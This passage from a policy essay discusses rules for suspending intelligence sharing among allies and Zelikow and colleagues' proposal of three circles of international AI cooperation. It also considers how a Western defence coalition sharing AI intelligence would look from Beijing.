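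Limiting the use of suspension as a threat would be harder. Members cannot give up suspension altogether, because the fear of losing future intelligence keeps a selfish state sharing. But they could agree to suspend only over how a partner shares, protects or uses intelligence. They could also state the reason, limit the suspension to the subject in dispute and keep sending warnings of immediate danger to life. Britain's restriction in the Caribbean would largely fit these rules, but the American pause in Ukraine would break them because Washington was trying to influence peace negotiations.

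No court could make the United States obey, and a government could always reduce its sharing quietly. Self-interest might restrain Washington a little, because threatening to suspend sharing could lead allies to develop their own sources, which would reduce American influence over them. Suppose an ally would lose 40 if American intelligence stopped, and could protect itself completely by spending 6 on its own sources. If it thinks the chance of a suspension is 5 percent, its expected loss is 2, and it should keep relying on Washington. If a threat raises that chance to 20 percent, the expected loss is 8, and it should spend the 6. This restraint is weakest where allies cannot buy a substitute, as with missile warnings in Ukraine.

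### Three circles of cooperation

Zelikow and colleagues propose putting unequal members in different groups, the smallest of which is a defence coalition. They compare the choice of members to the argument over sharing nuclear knowledge between 1942 and 1963, when even close allies could not count on keeping their access. The United States worked closely with Britain, then fell out with it and later repaired the relationship. President Eisenhower moved towards sharing more with allies, but President Kennedy retreated from this.

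A larger circle would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware. Outside China, these are mainly the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. One version would follow Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which offered countries peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. The leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with states that accepted safeguards, and might enforce the deal through export controls. Zelikow and colleagues think this idea is worth considering but do not endorse it.

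They would welcome China into the suppliers' group if it created its own AI safety institute. This seems optimistic while the United States is using export controls, the group's main tool, to keep advanced chips from China. Beijing might still join to get a say in the rules, but it would probably ask for chips in return.

The widest circle would exchange scientific findings, as the international report chaired by Yoshua Bengio already does with Chinese participation. The precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. Their discussions later came to influence high-level politics.

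Zelikow and colleagues prefer these circles to a universal treaty because they doubt that arms control is a good model for AI. Companies control the technology, and governments had not yet seriously studied how enemies might use it. A treaty modelled on nuclear agreements would also formally divide countries into "haves" and "have nots" before the countries with advanced AI had settled their own principles. Universal agreements on biological and chemical weapons also have a discouraging record. The successful nuclear agreements required each side to understand the other's security needs, and both sides to have some shared view of what inspectors could check.

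Some of these reasons have weakened since 2024. Governments have spent two years studying AI-enabled attacks, and the United States has begun to build a reporting system for companies. But the companies still control the models, and inspectors still lack proven tools for checking a secret AI project. The circles would also create their own "haves" and "have nots", because countries outside the defence coalition would have to wait for whatever its members chose to pass on.

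### How the inner circle would look from Beijing

The defence coalition would share intelligence about Chinese AI projects while building models designed to do severe harm. Its members would say they were learning to recognise an attack, but the Chinese government could think they were preparing one.

Beijing would learn little about the allies' intentions from the coalition's existence, since both peaceful and hostile governments would want one. If peaceful allies would form one with probability 0.90 and hostile allies with probability 0.95, its formation should lower Beijing's trust only from 0.40 to 0.39. But Beijing would see that the allies could now do it more harm, so it would need more trust before it should cooperate, as with the flaw in its power grid.

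The allies already spy on China and compare what they find, so Beijing would feel watched even without a coalition. Sharing can also clear an outsider of suspicion. Suppose Britain finds a Chinese company's AI agent in its power grid and fears an attack. If Japan and Canada report that the same agent entered a library catalogue and a weather service, an accident becomes a more likely explanation. Without those reports, Britain might retaliate over a mistake.

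This reply shows why the allies might come to suspect China less, but gives China no reason to suspect the allies less. The coalition would have to send some of its findings to Beijing to do that, perhaps through the planned US-China channel. It could commit to warning China about any agent or stolen model that threatened Chinese civilians, even when China could not have discovered the danger itself, and these warnings would serve as costly signals.

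The allies would never share everything with Beijing, especially not how they monitor Chinese military laboratories. They should also expect China to form its own group to share intelligence about American laboratories. If Washington would regard that group as a threat, it should not expect the American one to reassure Beijing.
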